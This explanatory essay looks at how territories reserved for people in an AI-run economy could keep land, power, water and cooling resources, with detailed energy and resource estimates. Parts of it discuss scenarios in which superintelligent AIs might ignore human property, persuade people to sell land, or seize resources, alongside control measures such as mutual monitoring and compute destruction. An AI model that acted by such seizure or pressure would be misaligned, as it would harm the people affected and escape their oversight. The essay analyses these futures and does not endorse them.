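# Resources that human enclaves would hold and AI-driven economies would want

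## What a human enclave is and who has proposed one

A human enclave is a territory that people control and that outsiders have promised to respect, inside an economy that AI systems mostly run. No such place exists yet. The idea comes from writers who expect machines to overtake people at nearly all paid work and have tried to work out where people would live afterwards and on whose terms. Some would set aside districts for people, and one would set aside the whole planet. Any such territory would hold land, sunlight, electricity, water and minerals, all of which AI industry uses.

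A human enclave might be a river valley where fifty thousand people elect a council, farm the valley floor, run their own schools and admit no machine as intelligent as a person. Beyond the hills, robots might mine ore and assemble more robots while AI systems decide what to build and trade with one another, and hardly anyone has a job. That would be an AI-driven economy, one in which AI systems and robots do most of the work, whether its formal owners are people or AI systems. A guarantee is the treaty, law or title by which outsiders promise to leave an enclave's land and resources alone. The valley's guarantee might be a treaty in which the governments beyond the hills promise never to dam the river or mine under the fields without the council's consent.

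### Moravec: the Earth for unmodified people

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to keep the entire Earth for people in roughly their present form. He expected robots to match general human competence in the 2030s and companies to need no human staff by about 2050. People would live off American social security pensions funded by taxes on those companies, and the government would gradually lower the retirement age to birth. Moravec also mentioned a scheme by James Albus, an official at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries.

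People in this future might therefore own shares, but their main asset would be the vote. Moravec saw no reason to give robots the vote and counted it among the very few advantages people would keep. Human voters would set the taxes, and their main task would be to protect their own retirement benefits.

Moravec proposed building the law into companies so that voters would have some control over companies much cleverer than themselves. In his design, powerful reasoning modules plan a company's actions, while much simpler modules score the possible outcomes as good or bad. Lawmakers would write corporate law, including human rights provisions, into the simple modules, so that the company would have no desire to cheat. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue one, by withholding services or by force. Antitrust clauses would split any company that grew too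 large.

Anyone who wanted to upgrade mind or body beyond broad human limits would have to renounce legal standing as a human being, including the subsidised income, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive a severance payment big enough to start a homestead in space. High taxes on large or dangerous plants would also push heavy industry off the planet.

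The scheme looks circular, since companies earn most of their income from human customers, who have money because governments tax the companies. It lasts only as long as the built-in law holds, and Moravec described how the law could fail. It would rarely apply to space divisions that had lost their parent firms, and it would fade as they redesigned themselves without human voters. In space, he thought, an entity that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten" for its space, materials and energy, and this might happen routinely to people who upgraded and left Earth too late. He suggested that the police clauses might grow into a planetary defence. The guarantee is therefore weakest for companies that no longer sell to Earth, which have the least reason to leave it alone.

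### Tegmark: zones under property rights

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) laid out twelve possible futures for readers to compare. In one, which he called libertarian utopia, people and machines share the planet with boundaries between them. He did not present it as a plan. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summed it up as peaceful coexistence "thanks to property rights".

Machine zones contain enormous factories and computing facilities and no biological life. In mixed zones, people live among robots, people with machine parts, and "uploads" (human minds that run as software). Human-only zones exclude technologically enhanced people and machines with human-level intelligence or above. Life there resembles life today, but with less poverty and better medicine.

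In this scenario, groups of people created the human-only zones early on by banding together and forbidding the sale of property to non-humans. In the mixed zones such sales are legal, and land is the only thing people own that the machines want to buy, so its price has become extremely high. Most landowners there have sold a small fraction of their land in return for a perpetual basic income for themselves and their descendants. The wealth gap between the AIs and the people in the human-only zones is far wider than the gap between Bill Gates and a homeless beggar.

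The guarantee is that superintelligent AIs (systems far more capable than any person) have agreed among themselves to protect the private property of every intelligent being and to have no other laws. Nobody else could enforce this rule, since nobody else can challenge their power. Tegmark doubted that this arrangement would last. He asked why a balance among several superintelligences should stay stable for millennia, and why machines that can do all human work better and more cheaply should respect human property at all. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested that AIs would respect people for having created them. Tegmark replied that people feel gratitude too, but still use birth control to thwart the DNA that made them. He added that even law-abiding AIs could obtain much of the land by persuading people to sell it.

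In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) interviewed Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, who makes a later argument that does not appeal to gratitude. Assadi wants AIs to have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own property, because he thinks they would then come to rely on the whole system of ownership and hesitate to damage it by robbing people. He gives the example of Alaska, where all the property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide it up, but he argues that they hold back largely because every other owner would then think "I might be next", and people who fear confiscation stop investing.

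Filan objected that Alaskans resemble other Americans and do useful work, whereas people in a fully automated economy would produce nothing. AIs could limit secure property rights to those who still contribute, which would exclude people. Assadi answered that AIs that are useful today will become obsolete. A weaker AI that has savings and expects better models to replace it would not want a rule that lets the strong take property from anyone who is no longer useful.

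This is a real reason for restraint, but only if AI progress continues and older AIs expect to fall behind. Filan pointed out that engineers can inspect and alter an AI far more easily than a brain, so AIs might upgrade and never face retirement. Assadi countered that people might also find ways to upgrade, perhaps as digital copies. The Alaskan example also involves seizing everything at once. A government that took one ore body and paid compensation would probably alarm other owners much less, since governments already do this.

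### AI 2040: Plan A: small zones for the machines

The most recent proposal confines the machines and leaves people nearly everything else. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the leader of the forecasting group, report that the scenario's authors give something like the plan a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

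By 2036 the scenario divides the world into three kinds of territory. In industrial special economic zones, a strip mine the size of a canyon might lie beside a city-sized factory with no people in it. "Arcologies" are complexes of towers and malls set in nature, far enough from existing cities to escape their zoning rules. The other 99 per cent of the world is historic and nature preserve, where Paris, New York and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025. The governments restrict AI-enabled industry to the zones and cap the growth of robot and computing production at fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario that quotes these terms, puts the American cap in 2032 at 80 million robots and the price of a permit for one robot at around $200,000. The reviewer was unsure what to make of the geographical limits.

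People would keep their existing property and also receive a "citizen's dividend". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a payment that is tied to the production of computing power and rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The review quotes $45,000 for 2032, so the starting figure is uncertain. The dividend would have to support most of the population, because only 8 per cent of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37.

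The guarantee is an agreement between states. Each government can audit the other's data centres, every party monitors the industrial zones, and either side can destroy the other's computing capacity if the deal collapses. Around 2040, once the governments are very sure that their AIs are "aligned", meaning they reliably pursue the goals people intend, they give those AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make everyday policy.

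These arrangements protect the two powers from each other and from runaway AI. The preserves are a by-product, and the scenario gives them little protection of their own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, points out that the agreement, which the scenario calls *The Deal*, has no settled procedure for disputes. When governments disagree about a risky kind of AI training, their leaders bargain and threaten, and the view of most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", prevails. A reply from the project's side conceded that nations would have to improvise case by case, but maintained that this is still better than having no agreement. Under this weighting, an enclave that refused a new mine would have little clout of its own and would depend on its national government to take its side.

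*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay on the land passage, raises the more basic problem that nobody in the scenario seems to create the preserves. By the essay's count, nature reserves now cover 18.43 per cent of the world, and governments are struggling to reach 30 per cent by 2030. The essay describes two ways to get from there to 99 per cent. People might drift away to the arcologies once their home regions have no jobs. This would produce a mass rewilding and would not preserve Paris, because empty buildings rot, and footpaths and wildlife populations need care. Alternatively, governments might negotiate the change, and somebody would have to decide whose neighbourhood becomes a warehouse and who pays to maintain everyone else's. If the market decides, the richest communities are the most likely to be preserved. A footnote describes a hypothetical relative who accepts a huge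 sum for land inside an industrial zone, and it leaves open the question of people who refuse to sell.

In the comments below the essay, one reader proposed that zoning law already turns inhabited regions into something like preserves by slowing construction. The essayist found this uncomfortable. The scenario relies on strong property rights to protect people during the transition, yet it places its new cities where planning law does not apply. Another reader doubted that land would run short at all, guessing that early superintelligence would need at most 1 per cent of the planet's surface and that minerals and energy would become scarce first. If that guess is right, the 99 per cent figure is arithmetically plausible, though a preserve on a good copper deposit would still face demand for the copper.

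### Why ownership matters more once labour does not

Outsiders today have ordinary reasons to treat a small community decently. They hire its workers and sell to its customers, and a strike or boycott costs them money. Full automation removes most of those reasons. Assadi distinguishes his proposal from an earlier one that assumed AIs would still hire people, for example to maintain data centres. His allows people to be "pure rentiers" who live entirely off what they own. Moravec expected poorer countries to attract robot companies with sites, raw materials and low taxes, because the companies would no longer need a trained population. Assadi also mentions that a weak group can inflict losses on a conqueror, as insurgencies have done, but he relies little on this.

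A dividend, a share or a vote keeps its worth only while others honour it, but a river or a copper deposit is useful to the outside economy even if every promise lapses. Physical resources are therefore the best thing an enclave has to bargain with, and also the best motive for breaking the guarantee. Tegmark wrote that the machines in his scenario "need nothing in return" from the human-only zones, yet they pay astronomical prices for land in the mixed zones next door. Both can be true only if the machines have no interest in the human-only land, or if the ban on selling it holds whatever they offer.

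Governments often broke their promises to indigenous peoples after prospectors found gold or oil on the promised land, and the fear is that guarantees to human enclaves would be broken in the same way. How justified that fear is depends on which of an enclave's resources an AI-driven economy would want and how much of each, and how soon that demand would reach the enclave's boundary. It also depends on how the inhabitants could lose those resources, from a fair sale to outright seizure, and on whether a territory with little that anyone wants would be any safer.

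## Electricity, sunlight and land

AI industry uses electricity at every stage. An enclave could supply it from a dam or power station it owns, or provide sunny land for solar panels. A solar farm large enough to run a data center takes up dozens of times as much land as the data center itself, so most of AI's demand for an enclave's land would be for generating power.

### From an empty site to a working chip

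A developer starts with a flat site of a few square kilometres that has road access and a fibre-optic cable. Power is harder to arrange. The developer can connect to the grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of power from a transmission line, or generate electricity on the site, usually by burning natural gas.

Utilities struggle to keep pace with data centre construction. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits. Slow grid connections have pushed American developers towards their own gas plants, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Such a plant has to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand by itself, so the developer must install 30 to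 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Gas turbines are also scarce, since orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. Only about a fifth of these gas projects have started clearing land or building, and most data centre companies would still prefer the grid.

On the campus, more equipment lowers the voltage again and feeds the racks, which are server cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. By 2027 a single rack could draw as much electricity at its peak as 65 households. Because many chips work in step on one task, demand can swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second. Operators install batteries to absorb these swings.

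The chips turn almost all of this electricity into heat. A rack can give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, and the equipment that carries this heat outdoors also uses electricity. Engineers therefore distinguish IT power, which the computing hardware draws, from the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), calculates a site's peak draw by multiplying its IT power by about 1.2 if one of the biggest cloud companies runs it, and by 1.4 for most other sites.

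### What data centres draw today

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is an average draw of 55 gigawatts, since drawing one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Total world electricity consumption that year was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent. That share includes ordinary data centres that hold email, films and bank records as well as those built for AI.

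In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, or 114 gigawatts on average. The figure comes from its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), which is based on governments' stated policies. An earlier projection was only slightly lower, at 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030. The agency also expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70 per cent by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). Much of the new supply would therefore come from fossil fuels, which need little land.

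Better chips and software have not held demand down. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but people now use AI to generate video and run agents on long jobs, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

The largest data centers already draw as much power as a city; San Diego, for example, draws about 800 megawatts on average. In November 2026, the largest on Epoch AI's list was Amazon's campus for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Elon Musk's AI company had 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in Memphis, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 824. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts with cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI infers its data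 center figures from chip counts or from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and estimates that about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Fewer than a hundred large planned AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese report on the International Energy Agency's November outlook. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the entire market's current peak demand. Developers will probably abandon some of these plans, but because data centres are concentrated in certain markets, a local grid can run short even though they use under 2 per cent of the world's electricity.

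### How much land solar power needs

Gas and nuclear plants produce far more power per hectare than solar farms, so a campus that runs on them adds little to the demand for land. Solar power matters to that demand because it could expand the furthest. Fossil fuels are finite and burning them heats the climate, large reactors take years to build, and wind and rivers could not supply an economy many times the size of today's.

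The best measurements of how much land solar farms use come from the United States. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, used satellite images to trace the outlines of 736 solar plants, 92 per cent of the large plants that opened there between 2007 and 2019. They divided each plant's yearly output by its area. The median plant with fixed panels produced 447 megawatt-hours per acre a year, and the median plant with panels that follow the sun produced 394. Averaged over the year, that is about 13 and 11 watts per square metre.

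Solar panels that turn to follow the sun each produce more electricity than fixed panels, but they need wider gaps so that they do not shade one another. The two designs therefore produce similar amounts per acre. Output per acre rose by 25 to 33 per cent between 2011 and 2019, mostly because the panels improved, and plants built since then probably produce even more.

Those outlines include the panels and the electrical equipment beside them, but not the rest of the property. At Copper Mountain 3 in Nevada, the panels cover 945 acres of a 1,375-acre lease, or 69 per cent. At that ratio, the output falls to 8 or 9 watts per square metre of leased land. The ratio varies because a flat rectangular site can be almost entirely usable, while wetlands reduce the usable share.

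In a later study, a McGill University team trained a neural network to find the edges of 719 solar farms in aerial photographs of the western United States, including their access roads, fences and buffer strips. The farms averaged 24.7 watts of capacity per square metre, according to pv magazine (2025). Capacity is output in full sun, and a solar farm in that region averages perhaps a quarter of it over the year, or about 6 watts per square metre.

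The two studies' figures differ partly because they draw site boundaries differently. Maps that trace only the panels can understate the fenced area by up to 34 per cent, and there is little public data on fence lines. In *Solar's Hidden Footprint*, The Nature Conservancy called for open data on the full extent of each site. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the age and spacing of the solar plants in each sample.

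| Area counted | Average output (watts per square metre) | Land needed for 55 gigawatts (square kilometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels and adjacent equipment, Bolinger and Bolinger | 11–13 | 4,400–5,000 |
| Whole lease, at the Copper Mountain 3 ratio | 8–9 | 6,300–7,100 |
| Whole project with roads and buffers, pv magazine, at a quarter of capacity | about 6 | about 9,000 |

A fair estimate for a real solar farm in a reasonably sunny place is 5 to 10 watts per square metre. The New Carlisle campus, including its cooling, needs about 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, so running it on solar power alone would take 120 to 250 square kilometres of solar farm. If the campus covers five square kilometres, its power supply would occupy 25 to 50 times as much land. Even perfectly efficient panels covering the whole campus could not power it, because the site would draw about 250 watts per square metre, while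 sunlight at a good location averages only about 200 over day and night.

Worldwide, solar farms that generated as much electricity as every data centre used in 2025 would cover at most 11,000 square kilometres, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the Earth's land. In McGill University's *Making solar power's land use more efficient*, Sarah Marie Jordaan, who led the 719-farm study, describes a second project, in which her team compared nearly 69,000 installations in 65 countries. The team concluded that reaching net-zero emissions with a great deal of solar power would need a negligible share of the world's land, although local damage could be substantial and the land available varies by region. Because that conclusion is about the energy system governments are planning, it does not cover an economy that keeps doubling after people have stopped working in it.

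### An enclave of 10,000 square kilometres

Solar farms covering an enclave of 10,000 square kilometres, about the size of Lebanon, would generate 50 to 100 gigawatts on average, assuming a yield of 5 to 10 watts per square metre. The world's data centres drew 55 gigawatts in 2025, so the enclave could have supplied roughly one to two times as much electricity as they used.

Nobody could live normally in an enclave covered entirely with solar panels. If the inhabitants leased out a tenth of the land and kept the rest for farms, towns and forest, the panels would yield 5 to 10 gigawatts, enough for two or three campuses the size of Fairwater. The river valley with fifty thousand people might cover only 500 square kilometres. Solar farms across all of it would yield 2.5 to 5 gigawatts, enough for one or two such campuses. The inhabitants would lose all their land, although an outsider could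 get about as much power from any other 500 square kilometres with similar sun.

The averages also leave out the difference between day and night. A solar farm that averages 50 gigawatts over the year may produce around 200 at noon in clear weather and nothing after dark, so a data centre that runs around the clock needs a large store of energy. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 per cent of the electricity put into them. A cheaper iron-air battery, which stores energy by turning iron ore into metal and releases it by letting the metal rust, might return about 55 per cent. These losses could reduce the enclave's steady supply by between a few per cent and about a third, depending on the battery.

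### The most that sunlight on land could supply

Engineers who wanted to expand solar power as fast as possible, and did not need panels to last 25 years, might use a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year. Machines would roll it out over bare ground, like the sheeting that farmers lay over crops, and fasten it with steel staples. Its active layers would be perovskites, crystals that absorb light very well in thin coats, although nobody yet makes such cells on the scale this would need.

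Average output per square metre is the product of average sunlight, panel efficiency, the share of the ground that panels cover, and the share of output left after dust, heat and wiring losses. The film would turn about 25 per cent of sunlight into electricity and cover all of the ground. With 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and 80 per cent of output left after losses, it would produce 200 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.8, or 40 watts per square metre. Across the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land, that would total about 6 petawatts, more than 300 times the 18 terawatts that people now use.

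The same formula explains why present-day solar farms produce much less. Panels cover only 40 to 50 per cent of the ground in farms where they are fixed and 25 to 40 per cent where they turn to follow the sun. A typical panel of the 2010s was about 17 per cent efficient. A fixed farm with 45 per cent cover therefore yields 200 × 0.17 × 0.45 × 0.8, or about 12 watts per square metre, close to what Bolinger and Bolinger measured. Roads, fences and unusable corners reduce this to 5 to 10 watts. If present-day solar farms covered all the world's land, they would supply 0.75 to 1.5 petawatts.

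No one could reach the 6-petawatt ceiling, which assumes that Antarctica and Siberia get as much sun as a good desert site and that no land is kept for crops, forests, cities or the factories that would use the power. It also excludes the oceans and panels in orbit. The ceiling is still useful as an estimate of the scale at which land runs short. One petawatt would take 25 million square kilometres, a sixth of all land, with thin film, and at least two thirds of all land with solar farms like today's.

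Better panels would also change the value of an enclave's land. The 10,000 square kilometres that yield 50 to 100 gigawatts with present methods would yield about 400 with thin film. Outsiders could get the same power from a quarter or less of the land, which would ease the pressure on protected territory if demand were modest. But if demand grows to use all the available supply, better panels would make every protected hectare more tempting.

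### Why some sites are worth more than others

Northern Germany receives about half as much sunlight per square metre in a year as the Sahara, so a solar farm there needs roughly twice the area for the same output. Fixed panels at high latitudes also need more space between rows, because the low sun casts long shadows. Measurements at American solar plants show both effects, with much scatter between plants. But as panels became cheaper in the 2010s, American developers built more of their farms in less sunny states, where customers and grid connections were nearby.

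Developers also like land that farmers have already cleared. About 38 per cent of the sites in the 719-farm study were once cropland. *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization* (2025) reports that 86 per cent of large solar farms in one American study region stood mainly on agricultural land. Good farmland is often flat, open and near a road, which solar builders also look for. If an enclave grew its own food, developers would want its fields before its hillsides.

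If the voltage stays the same, a power line that is twice as long needs four times as much metal, because its wire must also have twice the cross-section to keep the share of electricity lost as heat from rising. For the thin-film design, making the panels, the batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line takes about twice as much energy as making the same system with a 100-kilometre line. With a 3,000-kilometre line, it takes nearly six times as much.

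Data is much easier to move than power. Light crosses 3,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 15 milliseconds, which hardly matters for training a model or running an AI agent on a long task. A company can therefore put the data centre beside the solar panels and send only the results to distant customers. Epoch AI's rule of thumb treats buildings within 10 kilometres of one another as one data centre, but separate data centres can be a continent apart. Remoteness therefore protects a sunny enclave far from any city less than it may appear to. The enclave needs only one good cable to become a possible site for computing, while a steelworks or a robot factory would also need roads, ports and ore.

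Legal permission can outweigh all of these factors. The 2025 siting study sorts each local subdivision in its region by whether it has no zoning, permits large solar farms, has zoning laws that don't mention them, or prohibits them. Developers had built none on restricted land. This shows that legal limits can hold when developers have plenty of unrestricted farmland to use instead, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen once that land was full.

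### Dams, corridors and the right to say no

An enclave with little open land might still own a site of great value to the AI economy, such as a place to build a dam. The power in falling water is the weight of water that passes each second multiplied by the height of the drop. If the valley's river carries 200 cubic metres a second and a dam gives it a fall of 100 metres, the water delivers 196 megawatts, of which turbines can turn about 90 per cent into electricity. Solar farms would need 18 to 35 square kilometres to produce the same 180 megawatts on average, and batteries to supply power at night, whereas a dam can store water and release it after dark. The promise never to dam the river may therefore protect one of the most valuable things the valley has.

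A working grid connection can be worth more than the land around it. AI companies can build a data centre campus in under two years, and they lose money each month that finished buildings lack power. An enclave with an old aluminium smelter or a closed power station may own a substation and high-voltage lines that a newcomer would wait years to get. The same lines serve the enclave's homes and hospitals, so selling the connection could raise the inhabitants' power prices.

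The shortest route for a power line from a sunny desert to an industrial region may cross an enclave. Suppose the direct route is 1,000 kilometres and the route around the enclave is 1,200. To keep power losses the same, the longer line needs wire with 1.2 times the cross-section, and so 44 per cent more metal in total, along with a fifth more towers. The enclave can charge for passage up to about the extra cost of the detour. Above that, outsiders would save money by going around, so the extra cost limits both what the enclave can earn and what outsiders would gain by forcing a way through.

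Authority over permits is the least tangible of these assets, and the guarantee creates it. Local opposition and overloaded planning offices delay projects elsewhere, so a council that can approve a campus, a solar farm and a power line by itself has something scarce to offer. A council can also use this authority to refuse every application and keep the land as it is. Outsiders who want the land must then buy the council's consent or bypass the council, which has no power station or stored water to sell if the treaty fails.

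The dam, the substation and the corridor are most valuable while AI demand is small enough for a few good sites to meet a meaningful share of it. The valley's 180 megawatts would power about a seventh of the New Carlisle campus. In an economy that used hundreds of terawatts, the dam would supply a negligible share of the power, and the 500 square kilometres of sunlit ground around it would be worth more.

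## Water, cooling and minerals

An enclave's river could cool chips as well as drive turbines. In most climates, cooling them by evaporating water uses the least electricity. Outsiders might therefore want the enclave's river or groundwater even if they had no use for its land.

### How much water evaporative cooling takes

Evaporating a litre of water at 25 °C takes about 2,400 kilojoules. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so a site cooled only by evaporation uses about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat. A one-gigawatt site gives off 24 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day and would evaporate about 36 million litres. That is about 0.4 cubic metres a second, or 0.2 per cent of the flow of the valley's river.

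The site has to take in more water than it evaporates, because evaporation leaves dissolved minerals behind and operators drain off the remaining water before scale builds up in the equipment. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centres' demands on American water utilities, found that about 75 per cent of the water these centres take in evaporates. At that ratio the one-gigawatt site would withdraw 48 million litres a day and send 12 million to a treatment works. Other customers of public water systems use up only about 12 per cent of what they take and return the rest.

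Most data centres use much less than the theoretical 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, because they cool with outdoor air in mild weather and evaporate water only when it is hot. In the 2024 figures that Han and colleagues compiled for twelve large operators, consumption ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity, with a combined average of 0.57. Amazon reported 0.12 litres for 2025, compared with 1.15 for Google and an industry average of 0.84, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*. Amazon's own data centres used 9.5 billion litres that year, or 26 million a day, which is less than one one-gigawatt campus would evaporate if it cooled with water all year.

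These company figures are only roughly comparable. Some operators count all the water they withdraw, others count only what they consume, and few separate reclaimed wastewater from drinking water. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which presents a white paper funded by Amazon's cloud business, found that seven of the twenty largest operators publish no figure.

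AI data centres probably use more water per kilowatt-hour than ordinary ones. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a Pacific Institute brief (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), cites an estimate of 1.8 litres for AI data centres, five times the modelled American average for 2023. Removing a kilowatt-hour of chip heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 litres, but fans, pumps and power equipment give off heat too. If they added 20% to the heat from the chips and evaporation removed all of it, the site would use 1.8 litres. The brief also collects reported withdrawals for 65 large data centres around the world, with a median of 460,000 litres a day and a maximum of 14.6 million.

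Coal, gas and nuclear power stations also use water, which they evaporate to cool their steam. According to studies cited by Cooley and Shimabuku, a data centre's indirect water consumption, mostly at power stations, is 2.4 to 12 times its on-site consumption. Solar panels and wind turbines need very little water, so an AI economy that ran on sunlight would avoid most of this indirect consumption.

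### Cooling with little or no fresh water

In a data centre, air or liquid carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger, and a separate outdoor system then releases the heat to the air or a body of water. When a company advertises "closed-loop" cooling, it usually means that the indoor liquid recirculates. This uses almost no water, but the term does not specify how the outdoor system releases the heat. Han and colleagues describe an AI campus in Indiana that has such a loop but has still reserved 30 million litres of water a day for evaporative cooling in hot weather.

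Dry coolers use fans to blow outdoor air over pipes of warm liquid. They use no water but more electricity, especially on hot days, when the air is barely cooler than the liquid and the site has to run chillers. Han and colleagues compared two Nevada data centres owned by the same company. The one that relied mainly on dry cooling used 6 to 10 per cent more electricity over the year for the same computing. The gap is much wider at the summer peak, when evaporation cuts power use by 25 to 35 per cent, according to company disclosures. A site that gave up water would therefore draw a third to a half more power in the hottest hours. These peak figures may be high, because the companies were seeking water allocations.

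Over a year, an operator can therefore use more power instead of water. If the New Carlisle campus ran on solar power and used dry cooling, the 6 to 10 per cent increase in power use would add roughly 8 to 25 square kilometres to the 120 to 250 it would otherwise need.

In a cold climate, fans alone can remove a data centre's heat for most of the year. AI servers suit this method because their liquid cooling works at higher temperatures than the air cooling of ordinary servers. Even so, one AI campus in Wisconsin plans to take about 2.6 million litres of water on its peak day. Cold places also tend to get weak sunlight, so a northern enclave would attract data centres mainly if it had hydropower or a strong grid connection.

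A site on the coast or a large river can pump cold water through a heat exchanger and return it warmer. Each kilogram absorbs 42 kilojoules when it warms by 10 °C, so a one-gigawatt site would need about 24 cubic metres a second. Lifting that much water ten metres takes about 3 megawatts, or 0.3 per cent of the site's power. Spread through the whole flow of the valley's river, the site's heat would warm the water by about 1.2 °C, which might harm fish but would use up almost none of the water. Seawater works equally well if the pipes resist corrosion, and coastline is plentiful, so an enclave's shore has little scarcity value for cooling.

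### When an enclave's water is worth having

Whether a river can support data centres depends far more on where it is than on the cooling equipment. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computing rivers could cool at thirteen American data centre hubs if 30 per cent of each river's drought flow were set aside for wildlife. The estimate was 175 megawatts for Phoenix, Arizona, and 9,000 gigawatts for The Dalles, Oregon, which is about seven times the combined capacity of all power stations in the United States. The Oregon figure is a theoretical ceiling, but it means that water would never limit building there.

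Supplying data centres with water is hardest on the hottest day of a dry year, when they need the most, rivers are low and households are watering gardens. Cooley and Shimabuku report that data centres' water use on peak days is 3 to 30 times the yearly average. Small utilities have little spare capacity. In an American survey from 2006, the latest available, water systems that served between 10,000 and 50,000 people had on average 3.2 million litres a day of unused treatment capacity. The valley's fifty thousand people would probably have about as much, and the one-gigawatt site would need fifteen times that. Bringing a new source into service can take twenty years, according to Han and colleagues, and moving water long distances is generally impractical.

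Data centre operators can do without water for cooling, but they will pay and wait to have it. In Uruguay, Google planned a data centre that would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, then switched to air cooling after public opposition and the worst drought in seven decades. In Louisiana, a large technology company has committed up to $400 million to local water infrastructure to support its new data centres. The Indiana campus may not reach full capacity until 2031, when its water supply is due.

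As with a power-line corridor, the cost of the alternative limits what buyers would pay. The alternative to the valley's water is dry cooling, which would use 6 to 10 per cent more electricity, or 60 to 100 megawatts for a one-gigawatt site. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost $32 million to $53 million a year, plus the cost of extra generating capacity for the summer peak. The valley could charge up to about that much for its water, or roughly $600 to $1,100 a year for each inhabitant.

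Evaporation could not cool a much larger economy. A petawatt of heat would take about 13,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, a third of what all the world's rivers carry to the sea. Most sites would move to dry cooling or the coast long before then. An enclave's water is therefore most at risk early on, while AI companies still build near towns and using cheap water saves them a year or two.

### Waste heat crosses every boundary

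Cooling a building moves its heat outdoors, but the heat stays on Earth until it radiates to space. How much of that heat is new depends on the power source. Coal, oil, gas and uranium release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all the heat from them adds to what the planet must radiate. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts of heat for each watt of electricity it generates. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed as heat anyway.

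The natural flow is far larger. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc facing the sun, so the average is 340. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 per cent, which leaves 238 watts per square metre, or about 121,000 terawatts over the planet's 510 million square kilometres.

One per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs is about 1,200 terawatts, or 2.4 watts per square metre. An economy that produced this much heat from nuclear or fossil energy would use 67 times as much energy as the world does today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, and the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air at 2.7. The waste heat from such an economy would alone have nearly as strong a warming effect as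 those gases have now.

Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from a simple energy balance. A planet's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the surface settles at T × (1 + Q/F)^¼, where T is the original temperature and Q and F are the waste heat and absorbed sunlight per square metre. With T at 288 kelvin and Q at 1 per cent of F, the rise is 0.7 °C. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which traps heat. Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations of industrial regions, which showed a fifth to a half more warming, so about 1 °C is a fairer figure.

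The same formula gives a rise of 6 °C at about 10 petawatts. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of that size collapses biodiversity worldwide. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, define a "Kelvin limit" at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C, and calculate that growth of 15 per cent a year would reach it in 67 years. Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then, as the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out, so the first few degrees of warming matter far more to an enclave than that limit does.

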